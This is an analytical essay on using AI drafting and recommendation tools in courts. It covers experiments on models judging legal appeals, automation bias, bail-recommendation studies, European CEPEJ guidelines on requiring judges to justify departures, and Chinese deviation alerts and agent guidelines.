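Suttle and Lillis tested models on questions without an agreed answer, using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had split. Four models of varying skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as the judge. Because the advocates argued randomly assigned sides, each should have won about half the time if only the merits counted. Depending on the judging model, the stronger advocates won between 58 and 71 per cent of the time on average. The strongest beat the weakest in 63 to over 90 per cent of their contests.

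Human judges probably favour good advocates too, and these win rates don't show whether they do so less than software does. But if software decided the repair claim, the outcome might depend on whether the customer or the garage had paid for the better chatbot.

### Delay and inconsistency

The best argument for letting software decide cases is that it could shorten the wait for a decision. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, though these figures are now some years old. Under Article 6, people also have a right to a hearing within a reasonable time. If the customer waits two years for 2,500 euros because a judge must read every draft, the rule that protects her hearing also delays it.

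Delay is a good reason to give judges AI drafts, but a weaker reason to remove the judge, since drafts already save her time. Reviewing a draft fully uses up some of that time, so a court cannot claim both the full saving and full review. Ehrlich warns that the pressure that leads courts to adopt AI also reduces how much its output gets checked.

The argument that judges are inconsistent is harder to answer. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, whose work Tasioulas discusses, use "noise" for unwanted variation between decisions. The same judge may decide differently after her football team loses, some judges are harsher than others, and judges differ in how they react to particular kinds of case. Software can reduce all three kinds of variation. Making its output non-binding gives up part of that gain, because some variation returns whenever a judge departs from it.

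Consistency is valuable only if the decisions are right, as GPT-4.1's Wyoming results show, and some variation reflects reasonable disagreement over a loose standard. Yet two customers with identical claims against the same garage can fairly complain if one gets 2,000 euros and the other 3,000. CEPEJ asks that generative AI measurably improve both response times and the consistency of decisions. Reserving the decision to the judge can leave the parties with slower and less consistent decisions.

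The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas also discusses, goes further and would judge AI by its output alone. If a panel of experts found its judgments at least as persuasive as human ones, it could in principle replace judges. This answers the argument from error fairly well, and a legislature could then settle the question of authority. But it does not answer the arguments from responsibility and hearing, which concern how the state treats the person being judged. Someone who cares only about the output will find those arguments sentimental, and better models will not resolve that disagreement.

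Posner and Saran imagine a compromise in which AI resolves low-stakes disputes under mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges. CEPEJ's guidelines forbid total automation and guarantee meaningful access to a human judge. A right of appeal might provide that access, but the customer would have to realise that 2,500 euros was too little and then find the time and money to appeal.

### When oversight makes a bad tool respectable

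Ben Green objects to reserving the decision to the judge because he fears that it will make courts too willing to use software. He surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human input.

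He argues that governments allow algorithms they would not trust to act alone, on condition that a person oversees them. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably, and often override the algorithm in the wrong cases. In his view, requiring oversight therefore legitimises flawed tools without correcting their defects. It reassures the public, and it shifts blame from the officials and vendors who chose the tool to the person who used it.

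Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change any.

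Courts could improve oversight, for instance by having the judge reach a provisional view before she sees the tool's answer. Green thinks such steps can help but doubts they will be enough. Agencies adopt algorithms because they outperform people at some task, then ask those same people to check the results. Training reduces automation bias without removing it.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, which nobody can verify at the time of the decision, whereas a judge can check the invoices to see whether the garage paid the refund. This reply to Green works for facts and citations but is much weaker for the choice between 2,500 and 3,000 euros.

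A more basic reply is that quality control is only one reason for reserving the decision to the judge. Even a judge who catches no errors has legal authority that the software lacks. But that authority alone does not make her responsible for the decision, because responsibility requires control. If Green is right about what people can do, a judge who signs drafts is answering for decisions that are not really hers, which is close to his own complaint about blame.

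Green would keep humans involved. He wants agencies to justify a tool in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it in practice, and then obtain public approval. He also wants some uses banned outright, because even perfect oversight would not make an unjust tool acceptable.

Green would let a court use a drafting tool only after the court has shown that judges using it catch its mistakes, and for draft judgments he is right. CEPEJ does not expressly require this. It does want evaluations and audits, and it wants courts to be able to return to the old system if the new one brings no improvement. It also limits generative AI to technical support in cases involving fundamental rights, children or detention.

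## Whether judges should have to justify departing from a suggestion

Green worries mostly about judges who sign bad drafts, but judges can also reject good ones. A court that fears either mistake might ask judges to explain their decisions in writing. Paragraph 58 of the CEPEJ guidelines forbids asking for this explanation when a judge has departed from the tool's proposal. The ban looks odd at first, since judges routinely give reasons for their decisions and an unexplained decision is usually a bad sign.

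### The ordinary duty and the special one

If the judge in the repair claim awards 4,000 euros, she has to tell the garage which mechanic she believed, why it doesn't matter that the customer kept driving, and how she reached the amount. An appeal court can check these reasons against the file without knowing that the court uses AI. A duty to justify departing from the AI's suggestion would require her to add a sentence such as "The draft proposed 2,500 euros, which I reject because it deducts a refund that the garage never paid."

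Good reasons for 4,000 euros will often cover that point already, so the extra work may be small. But under the special duty, a correct and fully reasoned judgment can still be defective because the judge did not mention the tool. The duty also usually applies only to departures, so a judge who signs the draft need not explain why she agreed with it.

A judge may have to address an argument in the AI's draft even if she has no special duty to justify departing from the draft. If the garage's lawyer has read the draft and copies its argument about the refund into his own submissions, the judge must deal with that argument as she would with any serious point from a party, because the garage is now making it.

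CEPEJ wants decisions affecting personal liberty to have the highest level of human oversight and justification. A judge who detains someone therefore owes full reasons, whether the tool advised for or against detention. This partly justifies Kentucky's bail law, which recommended only leniency and so required a reason only from judges who were harsher than the recommendation. It would not justify a law that made judges explain why they had released someone.

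### How asking for reasons creates pressure

Suppose the software lets the judge sign the draft with one click but requires two sentences of justification if she changes the figure. Disagreeing then takes more work than agreeing. The difference is small on a single file, but on the fortieth file of the day, when she is hesitating between 2,500 and 2,800 euros, it may lead her to keep the suggested figure.

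The written explanations also stay in the system. A judge who departs from drafts builds up a collection of them that a court president can count and a losing party can quote, while a judge who signs every draft leaves none to criticise. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime. The calls came partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment, a complaint nobody would have made if there had been no assessment to depart from.

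This kind of exposure can change judges' decisions without improving them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who face competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or committed new offences changed little. Most European judges never face an election, but many depend on someone for promotion, which could create similar pressure.

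If departing from the draft takes more effort than agreeing with it and leaves a record that others can use, the draft gains a force that no statute gave it. It works much like a legal presumption, because it stands unless the judge justifies departing from it. Requiring that justification is also hard to reconcile with another part of the guidelines, in which CEPEJ asks judges to take a "critical, even dissenting, attitude" towards some of the software's proposals.

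How much this matters depends on the size of the burden. If two sentences don't move judges, the argument is correct but unimportant.

### What happened in Kentucky

The best evidence that small things influence judges' decisions comes from Kentucky. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, the state had assessed defendants' risk by algorithm since 1976. Its judges were therefore used to scores when the new bail law and its recommendations took effect on 8 June 2011.

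Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. During that time, a law introduced the recommendations, but the formula for the risk score stayed the same. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so their cases show what would probably have happened to other defendants without one.

Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The same law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences so that a change in who reached the judge would not distort the result.

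This first estimate is too high, because the law also required judges to be told the risk level. Some judges may have been reacting to a level they had not previously asked for. Albright therefore compared defendants on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. Someone who scores 13 is hardly safer than someone who scores 14, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation only for the first.

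After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common for defendants just below the line between "moderate" and "high" than for those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and because defendants above the line more often had a prior felony conviction. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

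That still assumes that judges had always heard the risk level. To test this, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same on both sides and only the label changes. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. With that correction, the recommendation's own effect in borderline cases is between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Albright reports this as a rise of 30 to 40 per cent, because only 16 per cent of defendants just above the line got lenient bail.

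The rate of lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent, in cases where someone with no criminal history was arrested for a misdemeanour. A judge learns nothing from being told that the risk is low in such a case, so the recommendation must have affected decisions in some way other than by informing the judge.

Albright thinks it protected judges from blame, and notes that judges in New York have routinely said that the law forced them to release people. The results fit that explanation, but also others. Judges may have thought they should respect a policy that elected politicians had just adopted, or they may have found it awkward to say "flight risk" about someone with a clean record.

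That last possibility matters most here because the study separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk level, but not from that of the duty to give a reason. The recommendation and the duty took effect on the same day and applied to the same defendants. Having to give a brief reason by phone could therefore account for some of the 30 to 40 per cent, or for none of it. The evidence from Kentucky does not prove that a duty to justify departures changes decisions.

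The study is also limited by having fewer than three months of data from before the law. Although it found an increase in lenient bail, the American Constitution Society (2018) reported in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia that such reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Lenient bail could increase without much effect on incarceration because some defendants who no longer had to post money would otherwise have paid it and gone home. Still, these findings are a reason not to assume that Kentucky's judges simply did as the tool suggested.

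### The judge's costs in numbers

Albright explains the cover theory with a simple model in which a judge compares the trouble each decision may bring her. The trouble from harsh bail is the chance that the defendant stays in jail, multiplied by how much she minds having jailed someone. The trouble from lenient bail is the chance that the defendant misbehaves, multiplied by the blame she would then receive. If a defendant misbehaves after harsh bail, she gets no blame, because her harshness looks justified.

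Albright uses only symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose harsh bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge counts jailing someone as a loss of 1. The expected loss from harsh bail is then 0.5. If the defendant has a 15 per cent chance of misbehaving and the judge counts the resulting blame as a loss of 4, the expected loss from lenient bail is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. The judge therefore chooses harsh bail.

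She then receives a recommendation of leniency, which contains no new information about the defendant but reduces the blame from 4 to 3. The expected blame from lenient bail is now 0.15 × 3 = 0.45, so she chooses that instead.

Albright's model doesn't include a burden for giving reasons, but it is easy to add one. Suppose justifying a departure places a burden of 0.15 on the judge, in time and exposure. Harsh bail, which departs from the recommendation, now carries a total burden of 0.65. Lenient bail still carries a burden of 0.6 if the recommendation gives her no protection from blame, so she will choose leniency even then. The last column of the table gives the risk of misbehaviour above which she would still set harsh bail.

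| Situation | Cost of harsh bail | Cost of lenient bail | Choice | Harsh only above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.50 | 0.60 | Harsh | 12.5% |
| Recommendation with cover | 0.50 | 0.45 | Lenient | 16.7% |
| Duty to justify, no cover | 0.65 | 0.60 | Lenient | 16.3% |
| Cover and duty | 0.65 | 0.45 | Lenient | 21.7% |

With these numbers, a minor duty to explain influences the judge about as much as the legislature's cover does. A burden of 0.05 would not have changed her decision, so the example shows only that a duty to explain can have this effect.

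The table also contains an argument for the duty. A judge who thinks the risk is 40 per cent will be harsh in all four situations, because lenient bail would mean a loss of at least 1.2 for her. The duty removes only the departures she doesn't feel strongly about, which is useful only if those tend to be the wrong ones. In the repair claim, a judge torn between 2,500 and 3,000 euros may have good grounds for either. A duty to justify departure would settle all such cases in favour of the software's figure, though nothing makes that figure better than hers.

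Judges can also be blamed for departing from a suggestion, not just protected from blame when they follow it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) modelled a person who chooses between a safe and a risky option. If she takes the risk against the algorithm's advice and things go badly, she suffers an additional loss. She therefore follows the advice too often, even when her own knowledge should have led her to ignore it. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest making the recommendations less cautious, and withholding information when the algorithm is least sure of the right answer. Requiring her to write down her reasons for taking the risk would probably increase the additional loss, because it would give critics something to quote.

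### Judges who depart and get it wrong

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gives good grounds for doubting the assumption made so far that departures are worth protecting. The study covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation for each defendant. They departed from the recommendation in 18 per cent of all cases, detaining 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm would have released and releasing 54 per cent of those whom it would have detained.

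A judge might depart from a suggestion just because she wants to release more people than the tool's designers did, which is a policy disagreement and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. Some of those defendants had been detained, so their behaviour if released had to be estimated. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the researchers could base the estimates on the people those judges released.

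About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, while the remaining 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had departed at random. On average, departures raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent.

This is the strongest evidence for a duty to justify departures. If most departures make things worse, it seems reasonable to make judges reconsider before departing. But the judges in this city could override the recommendation for any reason, so the study shows how departures turn out without such a duty, not whether a duty would improve them.

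Requiring judges to justify departures might not prevent bad ones. According to Angelova and colleagues, the weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor but would look like an acceptable reason for departing. These judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. No judge would give that case as a reason, and most would probably not know that it had affected them.

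The stronger judges seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and less to demographic factors such as race. Stronger and weaker judges departed about equally often, so a duty that made every departure harder would discourage good departures as well as bad ones. A court could not exempt only its best judges, because the estimates were too imprecise to measure each judge's performance reliably.

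Teaching judges which facts are worth considering, as Angelova and colleagues propose, might do more good. It would also leave each judge free to disagree.

The bail decisions in the study also differ greatly from the repair claim. The law allowed the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the researchers could later see whether released defendants had misbehaved. A civil judge has to interpret a contract, assess witnesses and decide the cost of a bad repair, and nobody can check the result in that way. There is a real argument for some duty to justify departing from bail tools with checked records, but applying it to draft judgments would first require evidence that judges who reject the drafts are usually wrong.

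### Does having to answer for a decision help?

Supporters of the duty can also point to research on automation bias, which began in aviation. In an experiment described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had students do a simulated flight task with a computer that gave instructions. The students knew that the computer sometimes erred and that their gauges never did. On average, they still followed 3.92 of the six instructions that contradicted the gauges.

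Making people answerable for their decisions is an obvious remedy for automation bias. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested it on two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it again in 2000. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021), in *Computer Says No*, summarise the later work as showing that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly, take in more information and show less automation bias.

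Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to their performance. A later analysis of the data suggested that pilots who already felt accountable performed better. Judges are more like pilots than students here, since they are experienced professionals who presumably feel responsible even without a requirement to give reasons. Wilkins notes in a thesis at Arizona State University that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and surprisingly little concerns automation.

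But even if accountability works, this research supports asking judges for reasons when they sign the computer's draft, whereas the duty that paragraph 58 forbids is to give reasons for departing from it. The students showed automation bias by obeying the computer when they shouldn't have, and having to explain each refusal would have given them another reason to obey.

The closest thing to a test of requiring written reasons comes from a university course. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had students write a short proposal for a data analysis, then gave each student eight suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Four were deliberately bad. One relied on an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to explain each decision in writing.

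The comparison covered 129 students. Those who had to give reasons still accepted 41 per cent of the bad suggestions, but those who gave none accepted 65 per cent. Acceptance of the good suggestions did not fall (it was 86 per cent with reasons and 81 per cent without). So the students who had to give reasons were better at telling good suggestions from bad, though Tao and colleagues found that many of the written reasons were superficial.

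The study by Tao and colleagues offers some support for requiring judges to give reasons whether they follow a suggestion or depart from it. It doesn't support requiring reasons only for departures, because the researchers did not test that. Their students also knew much less about the subject than a judge knows about law, and each had eight suggestions to consider, while a judge might have 80 files.

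*SimClinician* (2025) is a computer simulation of psychologists working with an AI system for diagnosis. When the simulated psychologists had to confirm their decision only when they overrode the AI, some kinds of override fell by two or three percentage points. No real psychologists took part, so the result reflects the program's assumptions, but it is consistent with the worry that extra steps discourage people from departing from a suggestion.

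No known experiment has compared judges who had to justify departing from a suggestion with judges who did not have to. The arguments for and against a special duty to justify departures therefore rely on inference from evidence about bail judges, students, pilots and models.

### The example of sentencing guidelines

American federal judges have had to justify departures from the federal sentencing guidelines for decades. The guidelines convert an offence and a criminal record into a range of months in prison. The range has been advisory since the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker* in 2005, but a judge must still give specific reasons for a sentence outside it. Under *Gall v. United States* (2007), a major departure needs a more significant justification than a minor one.

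The system lets an appeal court see at once where the judge left the range and whether the explanation makes sense. The commission that writes the guidelines can study the reasons and change a range that judges keep leaving. Defendants with similar records also have some protection against getting a harsh judge. In the repair claim, two customers of the same garage would similarly receive similar awards, or learn why they did not.

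Albright regards sentencing guidelines as closely related to algorithmic recommendations, and the two do work similarly. They differ in where the figure comes from. A public body set up by Congress writes the guidelines, publishes them and has to defend them. The defence lawyer can go through the calculation line by line and show that the range is wrong. When a judge explains a departure, she does so to a body with some authority over sentencing.

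A language model has no such authority over the price of a bad repair. It may also suggest 2,500 euros on Monday and 2,900 on Tuesday for the same file, because many models generate text partly at random. The judge would then have to justify departing from a number that the software might not have produced a day later. Even in the official system, miscalculated ranges have pulled sentences up or down.

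The guidelines show that judges can keep real discretion even when they must justify departures. But American law imposes that duty so that the range carries some weight. A European legislature might want the same for standard damages in small claims. If so, it would do better to publish a scale of awards, which lawyers could read and criticise, than to give that weight to whatever the software drafts.

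Courts can get most of the benefit for appeals from the ordinary duty to give reasons. If the judge explains why the garage owes 4,000 euros, the appeal court has what it needs. Knowing why she rejected the draft would help the software's supplier more than the court, since the supplier could correct the error about the refund wherever the software is used. She could report the error voluntarily and anonymously, with no effect on the case.

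### Asking for reasons either way

If the trouble with the special duty is that it burdens only departures, a court could require reasons for agreement too. In the bail example, this adds 0.15 to both options. Without cover, harsh bail costs 0.65 and lenient bail 0.75, so the judge is harsh again, exactly as she would have been with no recommendation. An equal burden cancels out. (It does not remove the effect of cover, which would still bring the cost of lenient bail down to 0.60.)

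With draft judgments, however, requiring reasons from judges whether they agree or disagree still makes disagreeing more work. A judge who agrees can write "I agree with the reasoning above" in a few seconds, while one who disagrees must explain what is wrong with the draft. A court could require more than a stock phrase, but the students in the course also wrote superficial reasons, and they were under far less pressure to hurry than a judge with a full list of cases.

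An equal rule, which requires a written reason on every file, also takes time. The judge with 80 files a day had time to write only six orders of her own. If each reason adds a minute, she has time for only four. The rule is meant to make her check suggestions more carefully, but it would leave her less time to correct the errors she finds.

Requiring a judge to explain her decision whether she follows a suggestion or not probably breaches paragraph 58 as well, because she must still explain her departures. The court could argue that she is not "specifically" justifying a departure if she would also have had to justify agreement, and the wording leaves some room for that. But paragraph 60 also covers pressure, and a form with the question "Why did you reject the draft?" is hard to describe as anything but pressure.

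It would be better to ask the judge what evidence in the file supports the amount awarded. She would have to answer whether she awarded 2,500 euros or 4,000, and her answer need not mention the draft. To support 2,500 euros, she would have to look for the invoice for the refund, and she would discover that there isn't one. This is the ordinary duty to give reasons, applied when she is most likely to skip it. Answering still takes time, so a court should ask only about the points that decide a case.

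### When the parties can see what the tool did

Even if a court doesn't make judges fill in a form or tick a box when they depart from a suggestion, a judge can still be under pressure to explain herself, because the parties may ask. Under paragraph 61, courts should clearly document any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making, and the parties have the right to know which parts of a decision it helped with. Suppose the judge used the tool's chronology but rejected its draft, which proposed 2,500 euros, and awarded 4,000. The garage learns that the court used AI, obtains the draft and appeals on the ground that even the court's own software proposed the lower sum.

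Paragraph 58 does not stop the garage from making that argument. If appeal courts take it seriously, judges will start to answer it in advance, and will in effect have the special duty again even though no rule imposes it. The deviation alerts in some Chinese courts create similar pressure, but from inside the court rather than from the losing party.

Paragraph 61 allows a narrower reading. The right covers elements that AI "assisted", and a rejected draft arguably assisted nothing. The judge would then disclose the chronology but not the draft's 2,500 euros. But the rejected draft may still have shaped the result by pulling her award down, and the customer would then have a better claim to see it than the garage. The narrow reading also fits poorly with paragraph 51, which calls for equal access to the outputs.

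Disclosure can also push judges to depart from a suggestion. CEPEJ wants specific procedures for challenging "AI-influenced" decisions. A judge who signs the draft unchanged is an obvious target, so a cautious one might change a few figures to show that the decision is her own. That would be no more independent than signing everything, and a customer might lose 100 euros because of it. Which pressure would be greater is hard to predict, and probably depends on whether appeal courts are more suspicious of judges who follow the software or of judges who don't.

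Secrecy would remove both pressures, but it would do more harm than good. If the tool's summary left out the email in which the garage admitted fault, the customer can complain about the omission only if she knows that the judge relied on a summary. The parties should therefore learn what the tool did, and appeal courts should limit how the parties can use that knowledge. The garage may argue that the award ignores a refund, and may borrow the draft's wording if the draft put that argument well. The appeal court should then decide whether there was a refund, giving no weight to the software's conclusion that there was.

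## Deviation alerts and the auxiliary principle in Chinese courts

The deviation alerts used in some Chinese courts are automatic warnings that a decision differs from those in similar cases. They can lead a judge's superiors to ask her for an explanation, although no law makes the software's answer binding.

Many of these alerts come from older statistical software, not from generative AI. They are relevant here because a court could attach the same kind of warning to a language model's draft.

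### Searching for similar cases

The alerts depend on databases of earlier judgments, which judges sometimes have to search themselves. In provisional rules from 2017, the Supreme People's Court required judges to search for similar cases before giving judgment, according to China Justice Observer. The Library of Congress's *China* (2020) explains that the court's July 2020 guidance requires the search only in certain circumstances, such as when someone proposes to submit the case for wider discussion.

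Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) pointed out that this guidance is not a judicial interpretation, the form in which the court lays down binding rules. According to the law firm CMS, in *PRC Supreme Court issues Guiding Opinion on using 'Precedents'*, guidance of this kind is not technically law but normally binds the lower courts in practice. Most of the judgments a search turns up don't bind the judge. Wang and Sun, in *Commentary on Supreme Court's Guiding Opinions on Similar Cases*, write that only the "guiding cases" published by the Supreme People's Court do, and only de facto.

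The judge's search results depend on which cases count as similar. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice, describes a court in Xinjiang that offers several ways to search. On the desktop site, the judge sets the criteria. The mobile app extracts key information from a document, and she can only choose from the tags it generates. If a similar app handled the repair claim, its tags might include "faulty repair" but not "garage admitted fault", and the search would then return many cases in which the customer had a weaker claim. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, a study based on fieldwork and documents, found that internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define which cases are similar.

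### From comparison to warning

Chinese courts were already testing an "abnormal judgment warning" when The Diplomat (2019) described their use of AI to assist and supervise judges. *Information Systems Dynamics* (2021) listed "intelligent analysis of judgment deviation" among the courts' systems.

According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the platform of the High People's Court in Jiangsu province captures the case file and compares a predicted sentence with the actual one. It expresses the gap as a "deviance ratio" and issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold.

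Suppose the software predicts 20 months for a theft and the judge decides on 30. If the ratio is the gap divided by the prediction, it is 50 per cent, and a threshold of 40 per cent would trigger a warning. The formula and numbers are illustrative, but a ratio of this kind has odd effects on very short and very long sentences. A gap of one month on a two-month prediction would trigger the warning, while a gap of three and a half years on a ten-year prediction would not.

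The prediction comes from past judgments. The Chinese study *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* (roughly, "Research on AI assistance for judges' decisions") proposes a method for detecting abnormal sentences, based on 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018 covering 62 charges. Its model relates sentence length to text extracted from the judgment. Such a method can show that a sentence is unusual but not that it is wrong. The judge may have been lenient because of a fact the model missed, or severe because the usual sentence is too low.

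Luo describes alerts, not limited to sentencing, that flag a draft judgment when it diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some platforms also propose a correction. The judge must then justify the deviation to the court's leadership before she can proceed. Her superiors therefore hear her reasons while she can still change her mind, whereas an appeal court would see them only after she had given judgment.

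An inquiry from a superior carries weight partly because court leaders still have some power over judges' cases. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, explains that presidents and division heads used to sign off on the judgments of front-line judges. Reforms that began in 2015 took this power away and made judges accountable for life for the quality of their cases. But leaders must still supervise four types of sensitive case, including cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. A deviation alert could easily suggest that a case belongs to this type.

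Under national guidance from 2021, a leader may then read the file, attend the hearing, or ask the judge to reconsider her judgment and report back. The leader may also send the case to a meeting of professional judges, which gives non-binding advice, or to the adjudication committee, a higher decision-making body within the court. 2018 rules in the city of Yibin did not let leaders change a ruling directly, but did let them replace the judge when necessary.

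If a court applied such a procedure to the repair claim, the judge would draft an award of 4,000 euros and the software would find that similar customers usually got about 2,500. Her division head would receive a warning and ask her to reconsider. She could explain that the usual deduction doesn't apply because the garage never paid the refund. If the division head disagreed, other judges would discuss the case. Nobody would have ordered her to award 2,500 euros, but she could have avoided all of this by doing so. (The example combines features of several courts, and no single court is known to follow exactly these steps.)

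### The written explanation reported in 2022

In July 2022, news reports described a much stricter system. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that AI had a role in every verdict in China. The story spread with the added claim that judges who rejected the AI's recommendation had to explain why in writing. The Decoder took this claim from the *Post*, and China Daily's Hong Kong edition also wrote that judges were expected to give reasons for the record.

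The *Post*'s report drew on an article by officials at the Supreme People's Court's information centre. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems*, describe software that recommends similar cases and legal provisions, helps draft documents and corrects errors in them. They write that it can assist judges through nearly the whole process and that every judge can access it from their desktop. They do not mention any requirement that judges consult it in every case or explain in writing why they reject its advice.

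The press coverage was also imprecise about workload. Xu and colleagues claim a cut of more than 30 per cent in judges' clerical work, but Chen reported a cut of over a third in their average workload.

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Judges must search for similar cases | Confirmed for certain circumstances under the 2020 guidance |
| Software warns of unusual decisions | Confirmed for some courts, including Jiangsu's High People's Court |
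| Leaders may ask a judge to reconsider | Confirmed for sensitive cases by the 2021 guidance that Papagianneas describes |
| Judges must justify deviations to their leaders | Reported by Luo from fieldwork and documents, without saying how many courts require it or whether the reasons must be in writing |
| Every judge must consult AI in every case | Not confirmed, and inconsistent with national policy since December 2022 |
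| Judges must explain every rejection in writing | Found in press reports but not in the article by Xu and colleagues or in any known national rule |

A local or internal rule could still require written explanations. Chinese courts do not publish all their rules on supervision, and Papagianneas notes that Yibin's rules are no longer publicly available.

In the closest documented practice, Yibin's platform flags sensitive cases and sends them to a court leader, who must review them. The platform records the leader's reasons for accepting or rejecting each flagged case, as well as any failure to respond. This is good evidence that at least one Chinese court has recorded people's reasons for rejecting the software's output, although those people were the judges' superiors.

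### The Opinions of December 2022

Five months after the press reports, the Supreme People's Court issued the Opinions, which treat AI results as reference material and let users decline the tools or stop using them. That option is hard to reconcile with any duty to consult AI in every case. Under the auxiliary principle in Article 5, AI may never decide in place of a judge, however far the technology advances, and whoever makes the decision is responsible for it.

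Article 5 also applies the reference rule to "judicial supervision and management". An alert is therefore not proof of a bad judgment, and a court president who disciplined a judge solely because of one would be treating it as more than a reference. But a president may still ask questions because of an alert, and those questions put pressure on the judge.

The Opinions kept the alerts. Article 10 lists them among the management tools that courts should develop, alongside software for detecting irregularities and preventing corruption.

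The right to stop using a tool may not help the judge much with deviation alerts. A judge who uses a drafting program can close it, but the user of an alert is arguably the leader who receives it, and nothing in the Opinions lets a judge opt out of supervision. The right would be far more valuable if it belonged to everyone whose work the software examines, but a corrupt judge could then switch off the software meant to catch her.

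"Auxiliary" probably means something different in China than in Europe. In *Same Words, Different Worlds* (2026), Lim and Akdemir argue that courts in China and in common law countries use other shared terms, such as "transparency" and "fairness", for quite different things. CEPEJ wants to protect the individual judge from pressure, including pressure from her own court. Papagianneas explains that Chinese law shields an individual judge from outside interference but not necessarily from her panel or the adjudication committee. A deviation alert therefore fits the Chinese idea of an auxiliary tool fairly well, although it contradicts the European one.

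### Shenzhen's drafting system and the statements of 2026

A deviation alert responds to a judgment the judge has already drafted, while Shenzhen's system helps her draft it. The city's courts introduced the system in 2023 for case filing, document review, hearings and drafting. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) reports that it also improved 85 other workflows, and that preparing a document now takes under five minutes instead of an hour. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, version 1.0, launched in 2024, combines the Supreme People's Court's own AI model with local development.

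By 2026 the system had assisted in over 600,000 cases, according to the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*. "Assisted" could mean anything from sorting a file to drafting the judgment. The figure also doesn't show how many drafts judges signed unchanged, so it is not evidence that the drafts are non-binding in practice.

The system now uses several AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human direction. The institute issued the guidelines jointly with the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and a Tsinghua University institute. The guidelines keep AI as an auxiliary tool and set out a "negative list" of four prohibitions. Courts may not delegate core decision-making to agents, feed them data that nobody has cleaned and checked, let them use uncertified components, or bypass safety controls.

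The ban on delegation covers "adjudicative and approval powers", so an agent may not decide the repair claim or approve the judge's decision on a superior's behalf. This limits automated supervision by keeping a person responsible at both levels, but it does not stop an agent from flagging her judgment for a superior to examine.

Two other parts of the guidelines could make it harder for a judge to ignore the software. One principle calls for "deep integration" of the technology into trial procedures, and the last prohibition protects audit trails. An audit trail can help a court trace how an error got into a judgment. Depending on what it records and who may read it, a supervisor could also use it to see every draft the judge rejected.

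Integration also affects the right to stop using a tool. Papagianneas observes that judges in fully paperless courts can hardly avoid the digital platform on which they manage their cases. Such a judge might be able to decline an AI draft but still have to use the system that records what she does instead.

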